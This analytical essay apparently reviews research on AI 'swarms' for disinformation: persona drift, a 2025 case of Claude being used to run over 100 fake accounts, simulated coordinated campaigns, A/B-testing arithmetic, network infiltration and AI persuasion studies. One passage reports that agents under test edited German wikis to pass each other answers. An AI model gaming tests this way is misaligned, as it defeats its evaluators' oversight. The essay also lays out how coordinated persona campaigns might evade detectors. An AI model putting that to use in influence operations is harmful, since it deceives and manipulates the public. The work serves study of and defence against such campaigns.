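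These models drifted away from the assistant, whereas Lestat and Michael Scott drifted towards it. The two results are compatible if models drift towards whatever character usually takes part in that kind of conversation. An invented pensioner who is often asked for recipes may then start to sound like a chatbot, while one who chats about her own life should stay in character longer.

An agent can remember a persona but fail to act as it. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the fault to the surrounding software, which supplied Paul's description when a session began but left it out when the session resumed, although the full conversation history was still there.

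Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault on purpose. When the software restated the persona at every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it gave the persona only at the start and then ran some automated check-ins, 37 of 40 sessions failed, for instance by treating Paul as a third party. A rich conversation with a person could keep an agent in character for a while without the description, and none of 20 such sessions had this lapse. But some agents that seemed to have recovered had not. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only one of 18 agents without the description answered as Paul. The others identified themselves as Claude, although they had been chatting normally. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul.

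Drift therefore looks more like an engineering problem than a barrier to swarms. Much social media writing is also far shorter than a hundred-round conversation, which gives a persona less time to fade. Still, most of this evidence comes from scripted tests that LLMs graded, and none of the experiments maintained an invented person among strangers for months. Abdulhai and colleagues also point out that real people change their minds, and that their consistency measures may penalise a persona for this realistic behaviour.

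### The influence-as-a-service operation

In April 2025 Anthropic announced that it had banned someone who was using Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the operation seems to have been a commercial service with clients in several countries. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site that quotes the company's full report, reports at least four campaigns. Some accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, and others supported development projects and politicians in Kenya. The messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic hadn't confirmed any link to a state.

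Claude decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, given the persona's politics and the client's aims. It also wrote replies in the persona's voice and language, wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting images. Structured files recorded each persona's attributes, past engagement and the themes it was promoting, so that the persona stayed consistent on both platforms.

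People still ran the business. They took on clients, developed separate political messages for each, chose the personas' political alignments, and operated the software that connected Claude to the accounts. Anthropic describes this kind of use as semi-autonomous. It fits the mixed operations that *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* predicts will come before full swarms, in which people supply strategy and local knowledge while AI supplies volume, translation and help maintaining personas.

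The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, and none of their content went viral. "Engaged with" is a weak measure of reach, because it can include a fake account liking a stranger's post, whether or not the stranger noticed or changed an opinion. The operators apparently weren't aiming for viral posts. They favoured long-term engagement and fairly moderate political views, as one would expect if they wanted the accounts to last.

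The operation's accounts survived long enough to build up a history, and the files kept its personas consistent. The evidence for the third kind of persistence, memory, is weaker. A log of an account's past engagement is a kind of memory, but it may fall far short of recalling that Ana's father was in hospital.

The 2025 operation also depended heavily on the software around the model. The operator had built the system of files and accounts, and Claude made decisions within it, helping to run 100 personas. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's safety tests, reports that a much later model, Claude Mythos Preview, still needed substantial human direction for most steps of an influence campaign and couldn't manage personas and networks effectively by itself. (The version with its full safety training refused the tasks from the start.) The test covered one model,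 and newer ones may well need less help.

Anthropic could end its part in the operation by banning the user. Any swarm that rents its model from a company has this weakness, but swarms using models that people can download and run themselves do not. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* cites experiments in which small models of this kind, running on ordinary hardware, made it quicker and cheaper to produce short political posts in a persona's voice. Nobody has yet tested these models in a coordinated campaign outside the laboratory.

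### Changing a community from within

Persistent accounts matter to Schroeder and colleagues mainly because of how they might affect the people around them. The researchers don't explain in detail how agents that stay in a community indefinitely would change its language and identity, but one can imagine the steps.

In a hypothetical parents' group, three of the forty regulars are AI agents. For months they swap recipes and complain about the buses, and the other members get to know them. Then they start calling a planned school merger "the closure". Some members pick up the word from members they like, newcomers take it for the normal term, and a few parents who support the merger stop posting. By then the group would keep using the word even without the agents.

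Human operators have already done the early part of this. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) used long-lived personas and shift work to maintain a patient, round-the-clock presence, which the volunteers who moderate most online groups can't match because they have to sleep. Agents could make that presence cheaper. A troll who spends a year posting about recipes draws a year's wages before producing anything political, while an agent costs only its computing.

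The later part of the claim, that a community's language and norms change, is conjecture. Schroeder and colleagues cite only a 2023 article by Brinkmann and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* to support it, and offer no measurements. The tens of thousands of contacts in the 2025 operation are not evidence that anyone began to talk differently.

The claim is also in some tension with itself. An agent has to sound like the group to be accepted, and the better it copies the group's way of talking, the less it changes how the group talks. It would have to fit in on nearly everything and push for change on very little. People with an agenda often do this in ordinary clubs and parties, but it makes a wholesale change of identity much less likely than a change in a few words or in which opinions feel safe to voice.

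The idea would be difficult to test. Online groups change their slang and interests anyway, so researchers would need to know which accounts were fake, when they joined, and how similar groups without them changed over the same period. Platforms hold most of that information. The claim is also hard to disprove because it sets no timescale. If a group sounds the same after six months, supporters of the claim can say the agents need more time.

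## Real-time coordination without constant central command

Schroeder and colleagues predict a shift away from central command, which would make it more common for agents to pick up wording from each other. For example, if three agents in a parents' group all start calling a school merger "the closure", an operator could have sent them the term, or two of them could have copied it from the third.

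### Three ways to coordinate accounts

Under *broadcast control*, every account carries out the same order from one controller. With a *hub*, each agent acts independently most of the time but periodically synchronises with a central node that collects results and sends new guidance. Under *peer coordination*, agents have no central node and adjust to one another by exchanging messages or watching what the others post.

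Suppose people start mocking a campaign's slogan. Bots under broadcast control will keep posting it until somebody changes their instructions. Agents with a hub can each defend the slogan or drop it, and at the next synchronisation the hub sends all of them the response that worked best. Under peer coordination, a few agents might try a new slogan, others might see it doing well and copy it, and the campaign would change its slogan without anyone deciding that it should.

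The automated accounts of 2016 mostly worked by broadcast control. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* explicitly excludes such systems from its definition of a swarm because accounts that repost centrally written messages on a fixed schedule are coordinated but don't adapt. The IRA troll farm was closer to a hub, since its staff received instructions each morning and wrote their own posts until the next. The lack of constant central command therefore distinguishes swarms from the botnets of 2016 much more clearly than from the IRA.

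The near-term swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe also has a hub, a central node that its agents occasionally synchronise with. The researchers say this blurs the line between command and "hive" behaviour, presumably because an observer could no longer tell whether a pattern came from an order or from the agents' reactions to one another. The "societies" the researchers imagine, with their own norms and division of labour, would coordinate peer to peer.

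The paper's definition of a swarm doesn't require agents to operate without constant central command, so a thousand agents following detailed instructions from one server could still qualify. The central node could itself be an AI agent, so its presence doesn't imply human supervision.

### Fifty agents on a simulated platform

Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested how much AI agents need to know about one another to run a campaign together. They built an imitation of Twitter with 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. Ten agents worked for the operation, promoting a political candidate and spreading a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed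 them.

Each simulation ran for 50 steps. At every step, the software recommended up to 100 posts to each agent, half from accounts it followed and half from other accounts chosen at random. Agents could post, comment, repost or follow someone. The researchers ran three versions of the simulation three times each, changing only what the operation's ten agents knew.

- **Common Goal:** each agent knew the objective but not who else was working towards it.
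- **Teammate Awareness:** each agent also had a list of its teammates' names, but no private channel for talking to them.
- **Collective Decision-Making:** every five steps, the agents met in a private channel and reviewed how their posts had done. Each proposed three recommendations, which a separate "orchestrator" agent merged into a ranked list of five and sent back to everyone.

Collective Decision-Making is thus a hub, despite its name, while Teammate Awareness is peer coordination by observation. No version used broadcast control.

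| Measure | Common Goal | Teammate Awareness | Collective Decision-Making | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten agents' reposts that went to one another | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Density of their network | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Clustering | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 | – |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | – |
| Similarity of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
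| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | – |
| Reposts by ordinary users, per operation post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Density is the fraction of possible connections that exist. One agent is connected to another if it has commented on or reposted the other's posts. Ten agents have 90 possible connections, and the number that existed rose from about 67 to about 80. Clustering measures how often two agents connected to the same third agent are also connected to each other, and reciprocity measures how often a connection runs both ways.

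On all three network measures, agents that only knew who their teammates were did about as well as agents that held meetings to plan together. In the logs, they often explained their actions by citing what teammates had done. One reposted a message because "it strongly supports my teammate's message", and others repeated content that had already drawn a reaction. The agents that held meetings settled on tactics known from human campaigns, such as boosting successful posts, agreeing on key phrases and promoting one another.

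Coordination also led ordinary users to repost the campaign's content more, but they commented at the same rate in all three versions, about one comment for every three posts. The audience didn't become more diverse either.

The finding about teammates holds for the shape of the network but is weaker for reposting overlap and hashtag use, where knowing the names produced less than half of the total gain (0.03 of 0.07 and 0.05 of 0.12, respectively). Planning together may also have had little room to improve the network, since 80 of the 90 possible connections already existed without it, a limit Orlando and colleagues acknowledge.

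It is also unclear whether the agents "merely" knew their teammates. According to the main text, they received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but an appendix describes the teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the agents were partly following instructions to coordinate.

In the Common Goal version, 82 per cent of an agent's reposts went to its teammates, although they were only nine of the 49 other accounts, or 18 per cent, and the agent had not been told who they were. A shared goal therefore produced most of the preference for teammates before agents were given a list of names. The private hashtag probably helped agents recognise teammates, and an agent looking for posts that praised the candidate would mostly have found its teammates' posts anyway.

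The authors list other limits: one language model, three runs per version, one hashtag, and a platform modelled only on X. The small number of agents is the most serious limit for claims about swarms. Ten agents can all monitor one another, but a thousand would have 999,000 possible connections, and each agent would see only a small fraction of its teammates' posts. The simulation also did not demonstrate real-time coordination, because each step took about an hour to compute, though faster hardware would shorten that time.

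### Conventions without a leader

Schroeder and colleagues cite an experiment for the idea that swarms could become societies. It is reported in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025. Baronchelli also co-wrote the swarm paper.

The agents in this experiment play a naming game. The software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five games. Its instructions mention only one partner, and nothing rewards the group as a whole for agreeing.

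In the main test, groups of 24 agents chose from ten letters and came to use a single one. With three of the four models, this happened within 15 rounds, where each round had as many pairings as there were agents. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In a two-letter version, agents running on Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match in their first game and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. A letter that gets ahead by luck therefore produces more matches, so more agents keep it and its lead grows.

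The groups also had preferences that their members lacked. Given a choice of Q or M and no history, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. Yet all 40 groups settled on M. The bias appeared as the agents built up memories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

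Flint Ashery and colleagues then planted agents in groups that had already agreed on one letter. These agents always played the other letter, and the number needed to convert the group varied greatly.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M, the favoured letter | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
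| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold for Llama 3.1 groups was zero, meaning they abandoned Q without any outside pressure. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

Larger groups of AI agents are more predictable. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extracted language models' choice probabilities and used them to simulate much larger populations choosing between two words. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) similarly reports that the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 agents to 500. Size alone doesn't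 seem to stop AI agents from agreeing, but what they agree on may depend more on the model than on the operator.

### Does a naming game tell us about campaigns?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions were spontaneous. They gave the game's rules to 14 models, most of which identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. The models could have been reproducing published research from their training data.

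Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this strategy would prevent agreement across a group if agents followed it rigidly, because different pairs would lock in different letters. They added that agents following a known script to a fixed outcome wouldn't give in to a planted minority. The reply is fairly convincing, particularly about the minority. The dispute hardly matters for swarms, though, because an operator can use agents that agree without a leader whether or not they learned how from published sociology research.

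The bigger problem is that choosing a letter is very different from running a campaign. The game rewards agents for matching, and it has no audience, no opponents and no penalty for looking alike. Flint Ashery and colleagues note that they paired agents at random rather than through a social network, and that letters are not real social norms. The experiment supports the claim that agents can form norms among themselves, but not that they can divide labour, because the game penalises them for making different choices. An operator might also not welcome the results on planted minorities, since outsiders could use the same effect to turn a swarm away from its purpose.

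Some evidence from outside the laboratory emerged by accident in May and June 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on timed questions discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis and used them to pass one another answers. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, and no hub organised them. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that the agents copied what they could see, roughly in proportion to how common it was. If a page took up a fifth of the list of recent edits, agents chose it about a fifth of the time. They also copied pieces of one another's usernames and shared labels such as "R4" for the fourth question. When the page they were editing and recent edits elsewhere favoured different forms, they followed the page 72 per cent of the time, so each page became internally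 consistent but different from the others.

This is much closer to a real online community than the naming game is, and a swarm would need this local variety to blend into many groups at once. But the agents were sharing test answers, not persuading anyone, and De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first can steer such a population. Although the agents agreed on a format, Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, found no robust link in the same episode between coordinating and making progress on the test.

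### Coordination against concealment

The definition's coordination condition requires agents to share an objective and vary their posts, but these requirements are in tension. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, closer coordination produced denser networks and more reposting of the same posts. Detectors look for such similarity, so closer coordination would have made the agents easier to find.

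The agents' posts were also far more alike than those of ordinary users. By that measure, the agents achieved the shared objective but not the variety. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because the measure captures meaning as well as wording. Ten agents promoting one candidate will write about much the same thing whatever their tone, while the ordinary users included both supporters and opponents.

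An operator might give up close coordination to keep a swarm hidden, even though planning together raised ordinary users' reposts from 0.75 to 1.19 per post in the simulation. But even the Common Goal agents, who didn't know their teammates, stood out, with a reposting overlap of 0.28 against 0.11 for ordinary users. These agents had no instructions to hide, though, and a real operator would probably give them some.

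Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detection more directly in *TeleTwin*. They inserted AI-written campaigns into an archive of 1.07 million real messages from 195 Telegram channels, so they knew which messages were fake. A detector that compared the meaning of messages found the loud campaigns but missed the quiet ones. Its false alarm rate also varied with a channel's political views, so making it more sensitive could penalise some real speakers more than others.

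They repeated the test in a simulated Telegram, where every detector failed because the AI-written background was about 40 times more uniform than the real one. The baseline in Orlando and colleagues' simulation may also be too uniform, because all 40 of its ordinary users ran on the same model. Real people are more varied, but real fans of a candidate repost one another constantly, so the true gap between a swarm and the public could be wider or narrower than 0.28 against 0.11.

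The Telegram results suggest that loose coordination can escape detection, but they can't show that it changes minds, because the messages were inserted into an old archive. Orlando and colleagues measured how far a campaign spread among simulated users, but didn't run a detector against it. Neither experiment therefore shows whether a campaign can be quiet enough to escape notice and still coordinated enough to make people think a view is widely shared.

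## Adaptation to feedback

Even an undetected campaign needs feedback on what works on its audience. The definition's third condition, real-time adaptation, covers several abilities, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

A campaign to turn a town against a wind farm, for example, could adapt in several ways. If a resident writes that the turbines would pay for a new school, a persona could reply in context by answering that point. If posts about noise get more shares than posts about cost, the personas could change their messages to focus more on noise. If commuters ignore both topics but birdwatchers don't, the campaign could choose a different audience by moving to birdwatching groups. If the council looks certain to approve the wind farm, the campaign might revise its aims and settle for a delay.

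| Kind of adaptation | Automated bots of 2016 | IRA | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in context | Stored replies to posts that met set conditions | Yes, by hand | Yes, as ordinary chatbots already do |
| Changing messages after seeing engagement | Only when somebody edited the script | Yes, at human speed | Plausible, at a speed that depends on the audience |
| Choosing different audiences | Only by fixed rules, such as following anyone who used a certain word | Yes, staff moved between groups | Plausible |
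| Revising the campaign's aims | No | Yes, managers could | Not part of the definition |

The IRA could do all of this because people did the work. Its managers could change even the campaign's purpose from one day to the next by giving staff new instructions. Somebody still sets the goal for a swarm with minimal oversight. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that societies of agents might abandon their designers' constraints, but an operator would probably regard that as a fault.

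Replying in context has the best evidence behind it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which LLMs tried to change people's minds on political issues. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversations shifted opinions more than the written messages did, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o (about 3 points on a 100-point scale) and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5 (about 3.6 points). But the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so they also contained more argument than the messages, and replying in context may explain only part of the difference.

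Short public replies have been studied less. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) says the persuasiveness of tailored replies that challenge hostile posts is comparatively underexplored.

### The arithmetic of a million A/B tests

The boldest claim about adaptation is that swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests". Schroeder and colleagues make this conditional on "sufficient signals" but don't say how many signals would be sufficient. A standard approximation gives an idea:

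n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

Here *n* is the number of views each version needs, *p* is the usual response rate, and *δ* is the difference the operator wants to detect. With *n* views per version, the operator has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5 per cent and 80 per cent chances.

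Suppose 2 per cent of viewers react to a post, and a new wording would raise that to 2.4 per cent. To detect the difference reliably, a test would need about 19,600 views of each version (16 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.004²), or 39,200 in total. A million such tests would need about 39 billion views, nearly five for every person alive. They would also produce roughly 800 million reactions, about three times as many as the IRA received on Instagram and Facebook combined.

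Large differences are much cheaper to find. If the new wording doubled the response from 2 to 4 per cent, each version would need only about 1,200 views, taking the midpoint of 3 per cent as *p*. A million tests would then need about 2.4 billion views. (Using the midpoint in the first example would raise 19,600 to about 21,500, which hardly matters here.)

A swarm of 10,000 accounts that each post ten times a day and get 200 views per post would have 20 million views a day. That is enough to run a million of the smaller tests in four months, but a million of the larger ones would take more than five years. The smaller tests would also stop being useful once the campaign had found the wordings that double its response. It would then have to look for smaller improvements, and halving the difference being tested for quadruples the views needed.

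The same objection applies to another passage, in which Schroeder and colleagues imagine agents running "thousands of experiments per hour" to suppress or mobilise voters. Even one thousand tests an hour would require 39 million views an hour at the smaller difference. Finding people to read that many variants is much harder than writing them with software.

Real campaigns run far fewer than a million tests. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed the complete archive of US campaign experiments from 2018 and 2020 on one testing platform. It contained 146 experiments, in which 51 campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. These experiments measured persuasion with surveys, which cost more than counting clicks, so a swarm could run more tests, but a million is nearly 7,000 times as many.

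### Learning from fewer views

An operator can act on weaker evidence than a scientist would require. If each wording in the first example got only 1,000 views, the better one would be ahead about seven times in ten. An operator who always picked the leader would make many mistakes, but most would matter little, because the wrong wording is usually only slightly worse than the alternative. If "micro" means tests this small, a million of them would need 2 billion views.

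Pooling results across many posts further reduces the number of views needed. Suppose a campaign wants to compare two options for each of ten features, such as an angry or amused tone and a short or long opening. Ten separate tests at 39,200 views each would take 392,000 views. If every post combines the options at random, each view counts towards all ten comparisons, so 39,200 views could be enough for all of them. This works only if the features' effects are fairly independent. If anger helps posts with short openings but hurts those with long ones, the campaign needs more data to detect the difference.

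A model can also learn from people's past responses to predict how they will respond to messages nobody has seen yet. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their 2025 experiments by training a *reward model*, a model that scores possible outputs, on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured people's opinions. At each turn, an LLM wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model predicted which would be most persuasive, and the participant saw only that one.

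Operators can learn more from written replies than from clicks. A lack of likes gives very little indication of why a persona's post failed, but if someone replies "nobody who lives here calls it that", an LLM can correct the wording after a single view. However, people who reply are unusual, and a campaign adapted mainly to their replies could end up aimed at the most argumentative members of a group.

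Testing on social media is also difficult because an A/B test needs comparable audiences, and a persona normally doesn't control who sees its posts. The platform's ranking system may show one version to more sympathetic people, or promote it because of a few lucky early likes. That version might then do better because of its audience. Repeating the comparison across many accounts would help, but it would use up more views and leave a pattern of related posts that investigators could find.

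Better statistics therefore reduce the number of views an operator needs to learn something from each test, but they don't bring in more viewers. Finding a good message is also of limited use to an operator who can't show it to many people. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), a summary of the study by Hewitt and colleagues, it is hard to predict which advertisements will persuade. Experiments help, but they mainly benefit campaigns that can afford to run the winning advertisements at scale.

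### Mapping networks and choosing communities

Schroeder and colleagues say that swarms can map and infiltrate communities, an ability that an operator with limited attention might try to use to focus on the right people. Such a map treats accounts as points and follower relationships as lines. Groups whose members mostly follow one another appear as dense clusters, and their posts indicate what they care about. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) similarly says that people susceptible to manipulation are relatively easy to identify from their online behaviour, engagement and profiles.

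The *Science* paper supports its claim with a simulation from *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, by Truong, Lou and colleagues (2019). *PNAS Nexus* published the final version in 2024. Menczer co-wrote both papers. The simulation used the real follower network of 10,006 Twitter accounts from June 2017, with about 1.8 million connections between them. All the accounts had shared political news, including at least one link to a low-quality source.

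At each step, a simulated user either posts something new or reshares a message from a feed of the latest 15. The chance of resharing a message is proportional to its appeal multiplied by its engagement and its recency. The researchers added about 500 fake accounts, equal to 5 per cent of the real ones, that posted only worthless content. They then measured the average quality of the messages in real users' feeds.

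They varied three tactics. *Infiltration* is the probability that a real user follows any given fake account. *Deception* is the probability that a fake account's post has the maximum possible appeal. *Flooding* is how much more exposure fake content gets than real content.

| Tactic | Strongest setting tested | Quality of feeds, compared with no fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 10% chance of following each fake account | Less than half |
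| Flooding | 32 times the exposure, with 1% infiltration | Less than 70% |
| Deception | Every fake post has maximum appeal, with 1% infiltration | About 70% |
| Infiltration with flooding or deception | As above, with 10% infiltration | 40% |
| All three | As above, with 10% infiltration | 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration does the most harm. That is convincing as a general point, since a fake account with no followers can't affect anyone, but part of infiltration's apparent effect comes from the high level they tested. At 10 per cent infiltration with 500 fake accounts, the average user would follow about 50 of them, alongside about 180 real accounts. At 1 per cent, the user would follow five.

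The results on targeting are harder to reconcile with the swarm paper. Truong and colleagues made some users more likely than others to follow the fake accounts, while keeping the total number of followers the same. Choosing followers at random did more damage to the network as a whole than targeting popular users, people who often shared misinformation, only liberals, or only conservatives. The targeted users were worse off, but the fake messages crowded one another out of the same feeds and left everyone else relatively untouched.

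Whether this counts against targeting depends on the operator's aim. In this model, an operator who wanted to lower the quality of information everywhere would do better with random followers, but one who wanted to influence a single community, such as birdwatchers near a wind farm, would accept having no effect on anyone else. The swarm paper describes both kinds of campaign. It also suggests that agents could work from the edges of a network, where mobilisation often begins, instead of seeking central positions, which fits the finding about popular users quite well.

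The researchers set the number of followers in the simulation and studied what happened next, so it doesn't show that AI agents can map a network or win followers with tailored appeals. The simulated users never unfollow anyone, and all behave alike apart from their place in the network. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the model measures the quality of information in circulation, not whether a community comes to agree with the operator.

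### A simulated campaign that revises its own plans

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of information operations (IO) co-written by Cha, Kunst and Schroeder of the swarm paper, simulates changes of opinion. On its simulated platform, LLM agents carry out a campaign in ten phases, from studying the audience to a final evaluation. In the ninth phase, adaptation, a manager agent reviews the results. It can then give the posting agents new guidance, send the campaign back to an earlier phase or let it finish. The manager can change the campaign's methods but not its aims, which the researchers fix before the simulation starts.

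The main experiments had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign agents. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with another that had the same civilians but no campaign. They also completed one run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign agents, which showed that the software works at that size.

Each civilian's opinion on a subject is a number from 0 to 10. When a civilian encounters a post, an LLM judge rates it, and the software calculates a change:

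change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

Suppose the judge gives a post 0.5 for persuasiveness and 0.8 for confidence, the civilian's trust in the source is 0.6, the update rate is 0.1, and the remaining factors are 1. The civilian's opinion rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.024. If the researchers had set the update rate at 0.2, it would have risen by 0.048.

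By the end, the campaigns had raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34, compared with the paired runs. All three differences were statistically significant, so the simulation produces them reliably. But because the researchers decided in advance that a post the judge finds persuasive will move an opinion, and by how much, the differences are not evidence of how real people would respond to the same posts. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

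The experiments also do not isolate the benefit of adapting. The comparison runs had no campaign agents or manager, so the difference reflects the whole campaign. A better test would have compared a campaign that revised its plans with one that kept its first plan. Most of the movement came while agents were first publishing or amplifying their content. These phases come before adaptation, although a campaign could return to them.

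In the simulation, support for eating insects rose as much as trust in Russia, but civilians wrote about Russia nearly three times as often, in 2.9 per cent of the posts measured against 1.0 per cent. Even under its simple rules, the amount people talked about a subject was a poor guide to how far their opinions had moved. A swarm that relied on engagement could therefore misjudge how much it had changed opinions.

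### How far optimisation changes minds

Experiments with real people by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 put some limits on what a self-optimising swarm could gain. Choosing replies with the reward model made open models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger GPT-4o model from August 2024. Leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect.

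This is quite a large improvement for an operator with a cheap model. But the training required opinion surveys before and after each conversation, while a swarm on social media would usually have only likes, shares and replies to learn from. The training also reduced the proportion of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, which would matter to an honest campaigner but might not matter to a malicious one.

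Personalisation had less effect than the swarm paper's emphasis on tailored appeals might suggest. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also trained models on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

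Other research has found larger benefits from personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised ChatGPT messages were significantly more influential than generic ones. Those studies covered subjects such as exercise and charitable donations. The political experiments used conversations, in which even a model with no background information can learn about someone from their replies, so personalisation may have added less.

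A campaign also has to decide what to optimise for. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In the second of two studies, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across conditions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

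Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who did. A swarm that tuned its messages to win over opponents could therefore be poor at getting supporters to act. Nothing in these experiments suggests that likes and shares would track either opinion change or signatures.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for AI persuasion. LLMs beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues and had weeks to prepare. Forty-three of the debaters then saw how much each of their conversations had changed someone's opinion, and what the AI would have written instead. After about eight hours of this coaching, they used 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point,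 which was not statistically significant. Detailed feedback doesn't guarantee much improvement, at least for people who are already skilled at persuasion.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. A swarm persona that answers every comment instantly with 294 words will not pass as a neighbour for long. To stay hidden, it may have to give up most of the AI's advantage over skilled people in these experiments, although it would still be as persuasive as a coached debater and far cheaper.

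Most of the effect also faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

All these participants were paid, and the conversations in the debater experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people scrolling through a feed will give a stranger that much time. In another version of the swarm paper, Schroeder and colleagues concede that field experiments still find "modest, if any, attitude shifts". A swarm might make up for short exchanges by having many of them, since a persona with a memory could return to the same person for months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

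## Imitation of human language and posting rhythm

A persona that talks to the same people for months has to keep passing as one of them. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to show "human-level mimicry", which combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a post can read as if a person wrote it. The second is that an account can behave as if a person runs it, with a believable profile, pauses for sleep, and a mix of jokes, replies and complaints. The third is that a group of accounts can appear unrelated.

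An operation can publish posts that read as human and still fail to hide the links between its accounts. The Internet Research Agency's posts read as human because humans wrote them, but one computer ran accounts on both the political left and right, so anyone with the data could connect them.

The paper's argument that swarms can evade older detectors depends on its claim about groups of accounts, because those detectors compare accounts with one another. Of the kinds of mimicry the paper lists, only irregular posting times directly affect whether accounts post in sync. Better slang and profile pictures won't hide the fact that two accounts always post in the same minute.

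### Posts that read as human

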